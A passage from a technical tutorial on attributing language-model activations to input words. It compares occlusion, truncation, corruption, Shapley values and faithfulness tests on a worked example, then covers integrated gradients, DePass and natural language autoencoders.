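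For corruption, suppose that a word naming a rival country subtracts 0.2 from the readout. Replacing "Paris" with "Italy" then gives a readout of 1.2, which is 1.0 from "French" plus 0.4 from the pair minus 0.2 from "Italy". "Paris" therefore scores 0.2, and so does "French" when "Italy" replaces it. Replacing either "river" or "bank" with a neutral word such as "chair" breaks the pair and leaves 1.0, so each scores 0.4.

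The 0.2 comes entirely from "Italy". If the replacement for "Paris" and "French" were "chair", both would score 0, and the corruption map would be identical to the occlusion map. Replacing "river" with "Italy" would lower the readout to 0.8 and give "river" a score of 0.6. If the neuron also accepted "stream" as half of the pair, replacing "river" with "stream" would give a score of 0. Averaging over several replacements combines these results, so an equal mix of "Italy" and "chair" would give "Paris" a score of 0.1.

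In a real model, the replacement can account for nearly the whole score. *OmniTrace* (2026) traces the responses of models that take text, images, audio and video back to parts of their input. Replacing all the tokens of a random text passage with the same average embedding divided a token's probability by about 5.5 (a loss of 1.70 nats per token), whichever passage it was. Blank tokens lowered it by 3 percent (0.03 nats). For video and audio, the two replacements gave similar results.

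### Redundancy and interaction

Occlusion misses the 1.0 that either "Paris" or "French" can supply alone, and it counts twice the 0.4 that needs both "river" and "bank", so its scores in the table add up to 1.4 − 1.0 + 0.4 = 0.8. If an effect needed three words, occlusion would count it three times.

Truncation counts each shared effect once but assigns all of it to the word at the critical cut. That word is "French" or "river" when the researcher removes words from the front, and "Paris" or "bank" when the researcher adds words starting from the front.

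Like occlusion, corruption can miss redundant words because it leaves the other words in place. A replacement that itself affects the activation can hide this by giving redundant words a score above zero, as "Italy" does.

Philosophers have a standard example of redundant causes. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is removed, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that research on the insides of neural networks systematically overlooks causes in this way.

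Mueller adds that nobody had yet shown exact, simultaneous redundancy between components of a large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up to some extent, so removing one still reduces the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda report a related case, in which other components made up for about 70 percent of the effect lost when a researcher disabled one. If "French" made up for the loss of "Paris" to the same degree, "Paris" would score about 0.3 by occlusion instead of 0.

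Exact redundancy is more likely among words than among components, since a text can repeat a name. Mueller also warns against treating missed causes as a harmless loss of detail, because a model may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Many words may indicate the topic, while a negation often depends on a single "not". An occlusion map may then show a high score for "not" and low scores for every word about the topic, even if the topic has the larger effect on the activation.

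### Removing two words together

Removing "Paris" and "French" together lowers the readout from 1.4 to 0.4, although removing either one alone changes nothing. This exposes the redundancy. For any two words i and j, a researcher can compare the joint removal with the single ones:

I(i, j) = R − R(without i) − R(without j) + R(without both)

The four words form six pairs:

- "Paris" and "French": 1.4 − 1.4 − 1.4 + 0.4 = −1.0
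- "river" and "bank": 1.4 − 1.0 − 1.0 + 1.0 = +0.4
- each of the four mixed pairs, such as "Paris" and "river": 1.4 − 1.4 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 0

When the words raise the readout, a negative value means their effects overlap, a positive value means they depend on each other, and zero means they act independently.

The formula fails for squared distances, which don't add up even when the two words act independently. Putting the activations themselves into the formula fixes this. The result is a vector whose length is zero when the two words act independently.

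Testing every pair of words in a 40-word text takes 780 runs on top of those for occlusion, and it still misses information that occurs three times, because removing any two copies leaves the third. It's usually better to guess which words belong together, such as all the references to France, and remove the whole group.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses the same problem in dividing credit among a team of AI agents. It gives each agent an identical clone and adds up the copies' scores. A researcher could adapt this to text by stating a fact twice. If the original statement's occlusion score then drops to zero, the method caused the drop, since the model now has more evidence for the fact.

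### Adding one word at a time

The opposite of occlusion is to start with only the read word, add one other word, record the readout, and remove the added word before trying the next. In the example, "Paris" and "French" each score 1.0, and "river" and "bank" each score 0. Unlike occlusion, this method detects the redundant words but misses the pair.

The same contrast holds for components inside a network. Restoring single activations reveals redundant components, while corrupting single activations reveals components the model needs together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third kind, components with additive effects, which both experiments reveal.

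Chen and colleagues combine the two experiments to tell the three kinds apart. The same comparison works for words:

| | High score when added alone | Near zero when added alone |
|---|---|---|
| **High score when removed** | The word has an effect of its own | The word needs another word |
| **Near zero when removed** | Another word supplies the same information | The word has no effect, or a more complicated one |

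The two kinds of score need comparable scales. If the cut-off for a "high" score is too strict in one of the experiments, the comparison misclassifies words with independent effects as redundant or as needing a partner. Chen and colleagues found this problem with network components and introduced a score to measure it. The problem may be worse for words, because one word followed by the read word is a much stranger text than a sentence with a gap.

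### Shapley values

Cutting and growing from the front are two of the many orders in which a researcher can add or remove the words. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team, averages over all of them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, give the formula. For a text of n words, leaving out the fixed read word, it is

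φ(i) = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [ R(words before i, and i itself) − R(words before i) ]

"Before" refers to the order in which the researcher adds the words. They keep their usual places in the text.

Four words can be added in 24 orders. "Paris" adds 1.0 in the 12 orders where it comes before "French" and nothing in the other 12, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The same holds for "French". "River" adds 0.4 in the 12 orders where it comes after "bank" and nothing in the rest, so "river" and "bank" each get 0.2. The four values add up to 1.4 because the contributions add up to 1.4 in every order.

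The occlusion score is the part of this average where all the other words are already present. This happens only when the word comes last, in one order out of n. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use this to show that occlusion scores cannot be Shapley values unless a word has no effect in any smaller set of words.

The exact calculation needs the readout for every subset of the words, which takes 16 runs for four words and about a trillion for 40. *TokenShapley* (2025) points out that exact values are practical to compute for nearest-neighbour models, which predict by looking up similar examples, but a transformer's activations don't come from such a model.

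Researchers usually average over a random sample of orders instead. In one random order, "Paris" contributes either 0 or 1.0, so the average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.05. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that the guaranteed accuracy of such estimates can be poor.

A method that needs far less computation, only 2n runs, also works in this example. The average of cutting from the front (0, 1.0, 0.4, 0) and growing from the front (1.0, 0, 0, 0.4) is exactly (0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2). Each direction gives a pair's shared effect to a different word, so the average splits it evenly. This works for any text in which words act only singly or in pairs, but it fails for larger groups. If a text names a city three times and one mention is enough, the two directions average to 0.5, 0 and 0.5, while the Shapley values are one third each. To check for such groups, the researcher can repeat the procedure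 with a different order and its reverse. If the average changes by more than the noise, at least three words are acting together.

Shapley values don't distinguish redundancy from interaction. A score of 0.5 for "Paris" could mean that "French" supplies the same information, that "Paris" needs "French" to have any effect, or that "Paris" always adds 0.5 on its own. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) notes that individual scores assume roughly additive effects, and it also computes scores for interactions. It relates the interactions to syntax, idioms and the way a tokenizer splits words. In an idiom, words such as "kick" and "bucket" mean something together that neither means alone.

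The average also depends on how the researcher removes words. Most subsets in a Shapley calculation lack a large part of the text, so any distortion from the filler that replaces the missing words affects most of the runs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token and describes it as free of artefacts, but that claim is doubtful for a left-to-right model that was never trained on one.

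### What each map costs

The table gives the number of runs for n words before the read word, K replacements per word and m sampled orders. The last column is for n = 40, K = 20 and m = 100.

| Method | Question it answers | Blind spot | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting from the front | What does the word add to the words after it? | The earlier of two redundant words, and the later of two that need each other | n + 1 | 41 |
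| Growing from the front | What does the word add to the words before it? | The later of two redundant words, and the earlier of two that need each other | n + 1 | 41 |
| Occlusion | Does the readout need the word when all the others are present? | Redundant words | n + 1 | 41 |
| Corruption | How does the word differ from its replacements when all the others are present? | Redundant words, and anything the word shares with its replacements | nK + 1 | 801 |
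| Occlusion plus all pairs | Do two words overlap or need each other? | Information that occurs three times or more | n(n − 1)/2 + n + 1 | 821 |
| Shapley values, sampled | What does the word add on average? | Whether words are redundant, need each other or act independently | m(n − 1) + 2 | 3,902 |
| Shapley values, exact | The same | The same | 2ⁿ | about 1.1 trillion |

Cutting from the front processes about half as many tokens as occlusion, because the texts are half as long on average. Growing from the front takes even less compute in a left-to-right model. Each shortened text is the beginning of the full one, so the researcher can store the intermediate results from a single full run and recompute only the read word after each beginning. The whole map then takes about as much compute as two ordinary runs.

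None of the methods needs further runs for extra readouts or layers. Cutting, occlusion and corruption also need no further runs for extra read positions, because one run on a perturbed text gives the activation at every later word. But growing from the front needs a new computation for each word where the activation is read.

### The nearest published comparisons

No published study appears to compare all three maps on the same activations for text that a model has read. Neuron to Graph, by Foote and colleagues, comes closest. It uses all three methods but applies them in sequence, each to the result of the one before, so it never produces three separate maps.

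In the invented example, the truncation step works leftwards with a threshold of one half, here 0.7. The readout is 0 at "bank", 0.4 at "river" and 1.4 at "French", where the step stops and cuts "Paris". Without "Paris", the padding step gives "French" an importance of 1 − 0.4/1.4 = 0.71, although occlusion on the full text gave it 0. Truncating first has removed the redundancy between the two words, but no later step will give "Paris" a score. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a shorter account of the method, recommends a cut-off of 0.75, so "French" could drop out too.

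The other comparisons measure effects on a model's output. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) scored the parts of a text by deleting them one at a time and by two methods that delete several at once. One is a local version of Shapley values, and the other fits a linear model to texts with up to two or three parts missing. To judge each map, they deleted the highest-scoring parts, up to a fifth of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed, with a larger change indicating a better map.

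| Model and task | One at a time | Local Shapley | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, short news summaries | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, questions about a paragraph | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

Deleting one part at a time did nearly as well as methods that need more computation, but this is little evidence about redundancy. The local Shapley method considers only one or two neighbours on each side, so it can't detect when a sentence repeats one from five sentences earlier. For the larger models, all three methods also used one-at-a-time deletion to choose which sentences to examine in detail, which makes their maps more alike. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried corruption, filling the gaps with words suggested by BERT, and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

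Poerner and colleagues provide better evidence about redundancy and interaction. Besides deleting single words and replacing them with zero vectors, they tested a method that gives the network only short stretches of the text, one to six words long, and fits a linear model to the results. This resembles adding words to an empty text, so it should find redundant words and miss words that depend on distant context. For the LSTM, it found a word from the right kind of review in 93 percent of cases, more than either form of single-word occlusion. On the verbs, it found the subject in only 67 percent, fewer than either form. Choosing between singular and plural often requires the structure of the whole sentence, which a short stretch lacks.

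Results on outputs may not carry over to activations. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared several kinds of corruption on both. Replacing characters at random changed the output most, and keyboard typos changed it less, yet these two kinds disturbed the internal representations most. (Part of the internal change may arise because a misspelt word splits into different tokens.)

Mueller gives a more general reason. A word can affect an activation, and the activation can affect the output, without the word affecting the output. Mueller's example is a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him and ducks. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but he would also have lived without the boulder. In the same way, a word may change an activation while another part of the network cancels the effect on the output. The word would then score high on a map of the activation and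 near zero on a map of the output.

In a small Pythia model, Mueller also traced what feeds into one feature that responds to numbers in sequence. Earlier researchers had looked only for components that affect the model's output, and their results showed no apparent source for the feature. Mueller instead measured effects on the feature's own value and found a chain of features leading to it, which detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists.

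### Reading the disagreement

The maps can agree on a word's score even when the word has no effect of its own. In the invented example, "river" scores 0.4 by cutting from the front, occlusion and corruption, but has no effect without "bank". The maps agree because cutting from the front happens to remove "river" while "bank" is still there. Only growing from the front gives "river" a score of 0. A word that scores about the same by cutting from the front, growing from the front and occlusion probably has an effect of its own.

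If a word scores high when the researcher cuts from the front but near zero by occlusion, as "French" does, an earlier word probably supplies the same information. Growing the text from the front quickly finds that earlier word, because the score moves to it. Removing both words together will confirm the overlap.

The opposite pattern, a high occlusion score and a truncation score near zero, suggests that the word needs an earlier one. "Bank" has this pattern because the researcher has already cut "river" by the time they cut "bank". The earlier word probably has a high occlusion score too, so there are usually few candidates to test.

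If two methods give a word scores with opposite signs, this suggests that another word reverses its effect. Suppose a readout for positive tone is 0.5 for "not bad", −1.0 for "bad", −0.2 for "not" and 0 with both words removed. Occlusion removes only "bad", which therefore scores 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7. Truncation from the front removes "not" first, so "bad" scores −1.0 − 0 = −1.0. Both scores are correct, because "bad" lowers the readout on its own and raises it after "not".

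A word with a high corruption score and an occlusion score near zero should be tested again with a different kind of replacement. If the high corruption score disappears, it came from the inserted word. If it remains with many unrelated replacements, the position may be sensitive to whatever word is there, or the readout may be a distance that includes the differences between the replacements.

When deleting a word (occlusion) gives a higher score than replacing it (corruption), the word and its replacement may share what the activation encodes. For example, "Paris" and "Rome" are both cities. Deletion may also have damaged the grammar or changed what the neighbouring words mean. Replacing the word with one from an unrelated category that still fits the grammar can separate these explanations. If the readout then falls as far as it did with deletion, the activation probably depends on what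 "Paris" and "Rome" have in common.

A word can score near zero on every map and still matter. If a text names Paris three times and any one mention is enough to produce the whole effect, the middle mention scores zero under cutting, growing, occlusion and corruption with a neutral word. To rule this out, the researcher has to remove the other mentions and test the word again.

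## How to check an attribution map

If an attribution map is right, removing its highest-scoring words together should change the readout greatly, and keeping only those words should nearly reproduce the original readout. Most checks test one of these predictions. But the result depends on both the map and how the researcher removes the words.

### Removing the top words, or keeping only those

Let R(all) be the readout for the full text and R(top k only) the readout when just the k highest-scoring words remain in front of the read word. The two standard measures are

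comprehensiveness(k) = R(all) − R(all but the top k)

sufficiency(k) = R(all) − R(top k only)

When the words raise the readout, a good map has high comprehensiveness and sufficiency close to zero. DeYoung and colleagues introduced these two terms in 2020 for tests on a model's output.

A deletion curve plots the readout as the researcher removes words from the text, highest score first. An insertion curve plots it as they add words to an empty text in the same order. For a good map, the area under the deletion curve should be small and the area under the insertion curve large.

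A neuron's value or a projection can serve as R directly. For a whole activation a, the researcher can measure how much of it the top words preserve:

share kept = 1 − ‖a − a(top k only)‖² / ‖a − a(read word only)‖²

The share is 1 if the top words reproduce the activation exactly and 0 if they get no closer to it than the read word alone does. The test has to use the same readout as the map, because an accurate map of one neuron can easily fail a test on the whole vector.

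This short example reuses the invented text from the comparison of the three methods. Its readout is 1.0 if "Paris" or "French" is present, plus 0.4 if both "river" and "bank" are present. The table lists tied words in the order they appear in the text.

| Map | Order of words | Readout after removing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Deletion area | Readout after adding 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
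| Occlusion | river, bank, Paris, French | 1.4, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.925 | 0, 0, 0.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 0.625 |
| Cutting from the front | French, river, Paris, bank | 1.4, 1.4, 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.775 | 0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.4 | 0.925 |
| Shapley values | Paris, French, river, bank | 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.4 | 0.925 |

Each area is the average height of the curve when straight lines join its points. For the Shapley map's deletion curve, the averages of neighbouring readings are 1.4, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, so the area is their mean, 0.625.

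Shapley values do best over the whole deletion curve, but occlusion does better after a single deletion, with a readout of 1.0 compared with 1.4 for Shapley values. At k = 2, the Shapley map has a comprehensiveness of 1.0, compared with 0.4 for occlusion.

### When the test resembles the method

No map can score higher than occlusion in a test that deletes only the top word. Occlusion's top word is the one whose deletion lowers the readout most, so the test repeats the measurement that produced the map. With more deletions, occlusion is no longer guaranteed the best score, but the test still uses the same operation as the map. In Pham and colleagues' tests on film reviews, deletion and input marginalization each scored best on the test that used the same operation.

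A researcher can even train a method on the test. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, did this openly for parts of a network instead of words. Their method learns an order of importance by repeatedly replacing the lower-ranked parts with values from a contrasting prompt and adjusting the order to preserve the original answer. The benchmark they used also replaces the lower-ranked parts, and it scores the result by

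faithfulness(k) = [R(top k only) − R(none)] / [R(all) − R(none)]

where R is the gap between the model's scores for two answers. The final score is the area under this curve. Their method averaged 5.6, and the runner-up 1.95.

A selection that reproduced the full model's gap at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected parts often produced a far larger gap than the whole model does, presumably because the selection left out parts that reduce it. Likewise, if five words raise a neuron's value and three lower it, keeping only the five pushes faithfulness above 1. Arora and colleagues also point out that large selections dominate the area under the curve, so a random order gets about 0.25 just from the range between half of the parts and all of them. For a map of a 40-word text, the first few points of the curve are usually more informative than the area.

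The amount of text that a test removes can matter more than which words it removes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in the tests that Zhao and Shan used for ReAGent. In Huang and Chan's account of the sufficiency test, each token's embedding survives with a probability equal to its score and otherwise becomes zeros. The test then compares the prediction with the original one:

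soft sufficiency = 1 − (change with this text) / (change with every embedding at zero)

A map with higher scores overall keeps more words, so it tends to do better. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached 0.132, while six of the seven real methods kept between 8 and 21 words and reached at most 0.089.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a map's scores to the same power, which preserves the words' ranking. They choose the power so that every map keeps the same expected share of the words. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53 percent of the words on average, and their square roots, 0.9 and 0.5, keep 70 percent. With this correction, random scores came last in the sufficiency test on both Llama and Mistral 7B.

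The rankings still depended on whether the test removed the high-scoring words or kept them. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, which combines gradients with attention, ranked first of nine on both models when those words were removed and seventh on both when they were kept. In the removal test, random scores beat at least two real methods on each model. On one model, Grad-ELLM would have ranked fourth in that test without a single set of yes-or-no questions.

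### Missing information or strange text?

A large change after a deletion may mean that the model lost information it used, or that the remaining text is unlike anything it learned to handle. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) summarises earlier versions of this objection to deletion tests. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argued that importance scores on out-of-distribution inputs partly reflect the model's priors (its built-in tendencies) instead of the features it learned to use.

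Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, a small left-to-right model from Google, to measure how unusual the damaged texts were. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99 percent of the original film reviews. For each of three maps, they changed the highest-ranked words, covering between 10 and 50 percent of each text. The table shows the percentage of texts that were then out-of-distribution, averaged over that range.

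| What happened to the top words | Gradient map | Occlusion map | KernelSHAP map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Attention block | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Natural rewording by a small Pythia model | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

KernelSHAP fits a linear model to random removals, much as LIME does. The deletion row complicates comparisons between maps, because deletion produced four times as many strange texts with one map as with another. The figures for the attention block may overstate the problem. When part of the context is blocked, the model has less information for predicting the remaining words, which lowers the text's probability even if nothing else is wrong.

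For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the reviews, no method produced more than 2.3 percent. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as a sign that fine-tuned models tolerate damaged input. But a review with half its words masked is not natural text, so the low figure may only mean that this model's probabilities no longer reflect the damage. The table is a better guide to models without such fine-tuning, which most research on activations uses.

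### Editing the text into a natural alternative

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's own test avoids leaving gaps in the text. They train a second language model, the editor, to fill in masked words so that the text fits a given label.

1. The model under study classifies a text, and an attribution method ranks the words.
2. The researcher masks the top 10 percent of the tokens.
3. The editor fills the gaps with words that should produce the model's second choice of label.
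4. If the model keeps its original label, the researcher masks another 10 percent and tries again, up to 50 percent.

A better map should require masking fewer words. On film reviews, with the fine-tuned Gemma and the small Pythia editor, maps based on gradient size required masking 33.5 percent of the words on average, compared with 35.5 percent for occlusion and 44.6 percent for random maps. The differences were smaller with the instruction-tuned Gemma, where occlusion required 40.8 percent and random maps 44.8 percent. For that model, no method consistently beat random maps on news articles in four categories.

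Three editors gave similar rankings of the methods on both versions of Gemma. When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used deletion, filler tokens or attention blocks instead, the rankings agreed for the fine-tuned version but only weakly for the instruction-tuned one. This supports the objection, at least for left-to-right models not adapted to the task. The editors' agreement is weaker evidence that their ranking is correct, because the researchers trained all three in the same way.

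Like corruption, the test is biased towards positions where a new word can reverse the label, even if the original word had little effect. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model, and they tested only classification. To use the method on an activation, a researcher would have to give the editor a target for the readout, such as a negative value on the direction for positive tone. If the readout is a distance, it has no opposite value to use as a target.

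### Measuring the effect of strangeness

Every test of this kind has to change the text, so there is no version of it that leaves the distribution of inputs alone. In principle, averaging over every possible replacement at least avoids having to choose one. Shilpika and colleagues do this with the probabilities of the model itself, giving each candidate token w the weight

weight(w) = P(prompt with w) / sum over all tokens v of P(prompt with v)

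The average is then the expected activation under the model's own predictions for the missing word. Computing it requires one run for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt.

A cheaper answer is to accept some strangeness and measure how much it contributes. The simplest control applies the same operation to words that shouldn't matter:

excess change = change from the top k words − average change from k other words

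If deleting the top three words moves a projection by 2.0 and deleting three other words moves it by 0.6 on average, 1.4 is a fairer estimate than 2.0 of what the top three contribute. The comparison words should resemble the top ones in number of tokens, part of speech and distance from the read position, because deleting a verb damages a sentence more than deleting an adverb.

Comparing the top words with random sets also shows how easily chance could produce the result. Suppose 4 of 99 random sets of three words change the readout at least as much as the top three do. Including the top three, that makes 5 sets in 100, so the map is only just distinguishable from a random one. This comparison is most useful when the effect is measured as a distance, because every set of words then appears to have some effect.

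The researcher should also repeat the test with several fillers. If a word ranks high whether it is deleted, replaced with a line break or replaced with an unrelated noun, its score probably isn't due to any one of these choices. For random replacements, the spread of the results shows how uncertain their average is. If 20 replacements for a word have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of their average is 0.4/√20, or about 0.09, so a difference of 0.05 between two words is too small to distinguish from noise.

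### Planted facts

The controls above test whether a map does better than chance. To test whether it finds the right word, a researcher can write a text where the source of the information is known.

1. Insert a sentence such as "Dana lives in Oslo" into a neutral text that mentions no other city.
2. Make a copy with another city that has the same number of tokens, such as "Lima".
3. Read both activations at the same later token, subtract one from the other and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction u.
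4. Make an attribution map of the original text with a·u as the readout.

One test of an attribution map uses two texts that differ in a single word of a planted sentence, such as "Oslo" in one and "Lima" in the other. Any difference between their activations beyond the noise floor comes from that word, so the map should normally rank it first. The direction of this difference serves as the readout, and it is worthless if the difference is no larger than the noise. A corruption map that replaces "Oslo" with "Lima" passes automatically, because the same swap defined the readout, so it needs other replacements. Moving the planted sentence to the beginning, middle and end of the text shows whether a method favours words close to the read position.

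Known mechanisms can also be used to check an attribution map. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and by the end of layer 9 it has copied the "32" into the last token's activation. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* split that activation into 13 subspaces and replaced each with its value from a prompt about 1701. Replacing one 64-dimensional subspace cut the probability of a year after 1732 by 29.7 percentage points, and no other cut it by more than 5.4. A map of that subspace at the last token should therefore give "32" a high score.

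Subject-verb agreement provides many such texts, because the verb's form depends on its subject. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) built a set of 29,000 examples from real sentences and measured where the subject ranked in each map. Their score is 1 divided by the subject's rank, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. The methods they compared include two that divide the model's output score among the input tokens.

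| Model | ALTI-Logit | AttnLRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The ranking of the two methods reverses between the two models, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. A result on one family of models therefore doesn't reliably predict which method will work on another. Their choice of measure mattered just as much. When they instead counted how many tokens had the right sign (positive for the subject, zero or negative for the rest), both methods did worse than random maps on both models.

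The labels must also be correct. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence even when it belonged to a different verb. That error lowered ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from 0.81 to about 0.60, a drop larger than the gap between the two methods on that model.

Even correct labels only identify the word a grammarian would use. In Arras and colleagues' example "The officers that love the skater smile", the plural "love" also shows that "smile" should be plural. If the model relies on "love", an accurate map will rank it first and receive a lower score. This problem is less likely with a planted fact that appears only once.

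### Integrated gradients

Some methods score words without removing any, which makes them useful for comparison. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, usually embeddings of zero, and moves in small steps to the real embeddings. At each step it computes the gradient, the slope of the readout with respect to each embedding. If xᵢ is the embedding of word i and bᵢ its baseline,

score(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average gradient for word i along the path)

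With enough steps, the scores add up to R(x) − R(b).

A plain gradient at the original text would not work when the quantity being attributed is a distance from the original activation. That distance is zero at the original text, its lowest possible value, so small changes to any word barely affect it. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because most of its path lies away from the original text.

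The web viewer for subspaces of activations applies this method to its cosine readout, with ten steps. It freezes the attention weights at their original values because the researchers found the resulting maps more plausible. The maps then show which content the model copied but not why. For example, when the model uses the repetition of A in "A B … A" to retrieve B, only B gets a high score, although all three tokens play a part. The researchers also warn that the scores usually concentrate too much on the most recent token, and they offer no test of the maps' accuracy.

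Other evidence for the method is mixed. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test on film reviews, it needed 45.7 percent of the tokens with the fine-tuned Gemma, slightly worse than random, though the test used only five steps. Arora and colleagues found that it was good at picking small sets of important network parts. They also cite a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that methods with its main mathematical properties can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes. The method also has the problem of strange inputs, because the points along its path are scaled-down embeddings that match no text.

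### Splitting the activation itself

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, divide every activation into one part per input word and carry the parts through the network.

1. At the input, each token's embedding belongs entirely to that token.
2. Attention copies the parts with the weights from the original run.
3. In the feed-forward blocks, each neuron keeps its original value, and the words share its output. If part m contributes input zₘ to the neuron, its share is exp(zₘ) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all parts.

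The words' parts add up exactly to the real activation. The score of word m for a direction u is u·(part m), so the method applies directly to activations and needs no damaged text. In one example, a climate change feature in Llama 3.1 8B had a value of 7.5 at the word "environmental". The word "climate", 21 tokens earlier, contributed 9.4, and other words partly cancelled this contribution.

The exact sum doesn't prove that the division is right, because many divisions have the same sum. The formula gives a share even to a part that contributes nothing, because exp(0) is 1. If one of 40 words gives a neuron an input of 3 and the other 39 give it 0, that one word receives only 34 percent of the output. The scores also depend on how the researcher groups tokens. In a prompt about Catalonia, the two tokens of the name scored 6.16 and 1.27 separately but 6.38 as one word.

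Hong and colleagues defend the formula with a deletion test on short factual prompts. Deleting the 10 percent of tokens ranked highest changed the probability of the right answer by 80.8 percent, compared with 59.4 percent when each word's share was proportional to its input. This test checks the ranking of the words more than the size of their shares. The formula did much less well on sufficiency, since the probability still changed by 81.6 percent when only the top half of the tokens were kept, perhaps because half of a short prompt contains too little of the question. Across the main tests, DePass beat gradient and attention methods on comprehensiveness, but they did not compare it with occlusion.

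They also ran a test close to a planted-fact control. They put a false statement before a question and used a direction in the activations that separates true from false statements. They then used DePass to find the words that pushed activations towards "false", and masked those words. TACS, a rival method, masks tokens whose own activations look false. For Llama 2 7B, the false statements cut accuracy from 57.5 to 10.2 percent. Masking restored it to 43.1 percent with DePass and 25.7 percent with TACS. DePass also did better on this dataset with the other five models, but TACS did better with both Qwen2 models on a second dataset, TruthfulQA. The test measures recovered accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the masked words belonged to the false statement.

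DePass freezes the attention weights, so its scores leave out a word's effect on how the model attends to other words. Occlusion scores include that effect because the model recomputes its attention after each removal. Running occlusion again with the original attention weights, as Huang and Chan propose for their tests, separates this effect from the content the word supplies. If a word's score disappears in the second run, the word mattered because it changed the model's attention. If a word has a high DePass score but an occlusion score near zero, it probably supplied content, but the model could do without it because another word supplied the same content.

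## Perturbing a written description of the activation

Truncation, occlusion and corruption also work on a written description of an activation, provided a second model can turn the description back into a vector. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a way to train two models together as a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from those paragraphs alone.

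### How the two models work

Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then generates its description as it would any other text.

The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description inside a second fixed prompt and takes its own activation at the last token of that prompt. This vector lies in a different region of the space from the original activation because the model has read a description instead of the original text, as Šekrst and Geld explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). A learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a vector) moves it to the original activation's region.

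Write h for the activation, z for the description and ĥ(z) for the rebuilt vector. Training minimises the average error over many activations:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

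L does not reward readable English, and in some early runs the verbalizer began producing garbled text while the error kept falling. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. During the reinforcement stage, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's output close in style to those summaries.

They report the quality of the rebuilding as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). With h̄ for the average activation,

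FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The denominator is the error of a system that ignores the description and always guesses h̄. For activations of length 1, which the method uses throughout, this error equals 1 − ‖h̄‖², so it can't exceed 1. If h̄ has length 0.5, the constant guess has an average error of 0.75. An average reconstruction error of 0.30 then gives an FVE of 1 − 0.30/0.75 = 0.6.

FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs for three Claude models. The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* gives 0.752 for the released Qwen2.5-7B version, which describes activations from layer 20.

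### What a word's score measures

Occlusion scores each word of a description by how much the error grows without it:

score(i) = ‖h − ĥ(z without word i)‖² − ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Such a map covers only the words of the description. In the carrot example, a high score for "rabbit" doesn't show which words of the prompt led Claude to plan that rhyme.

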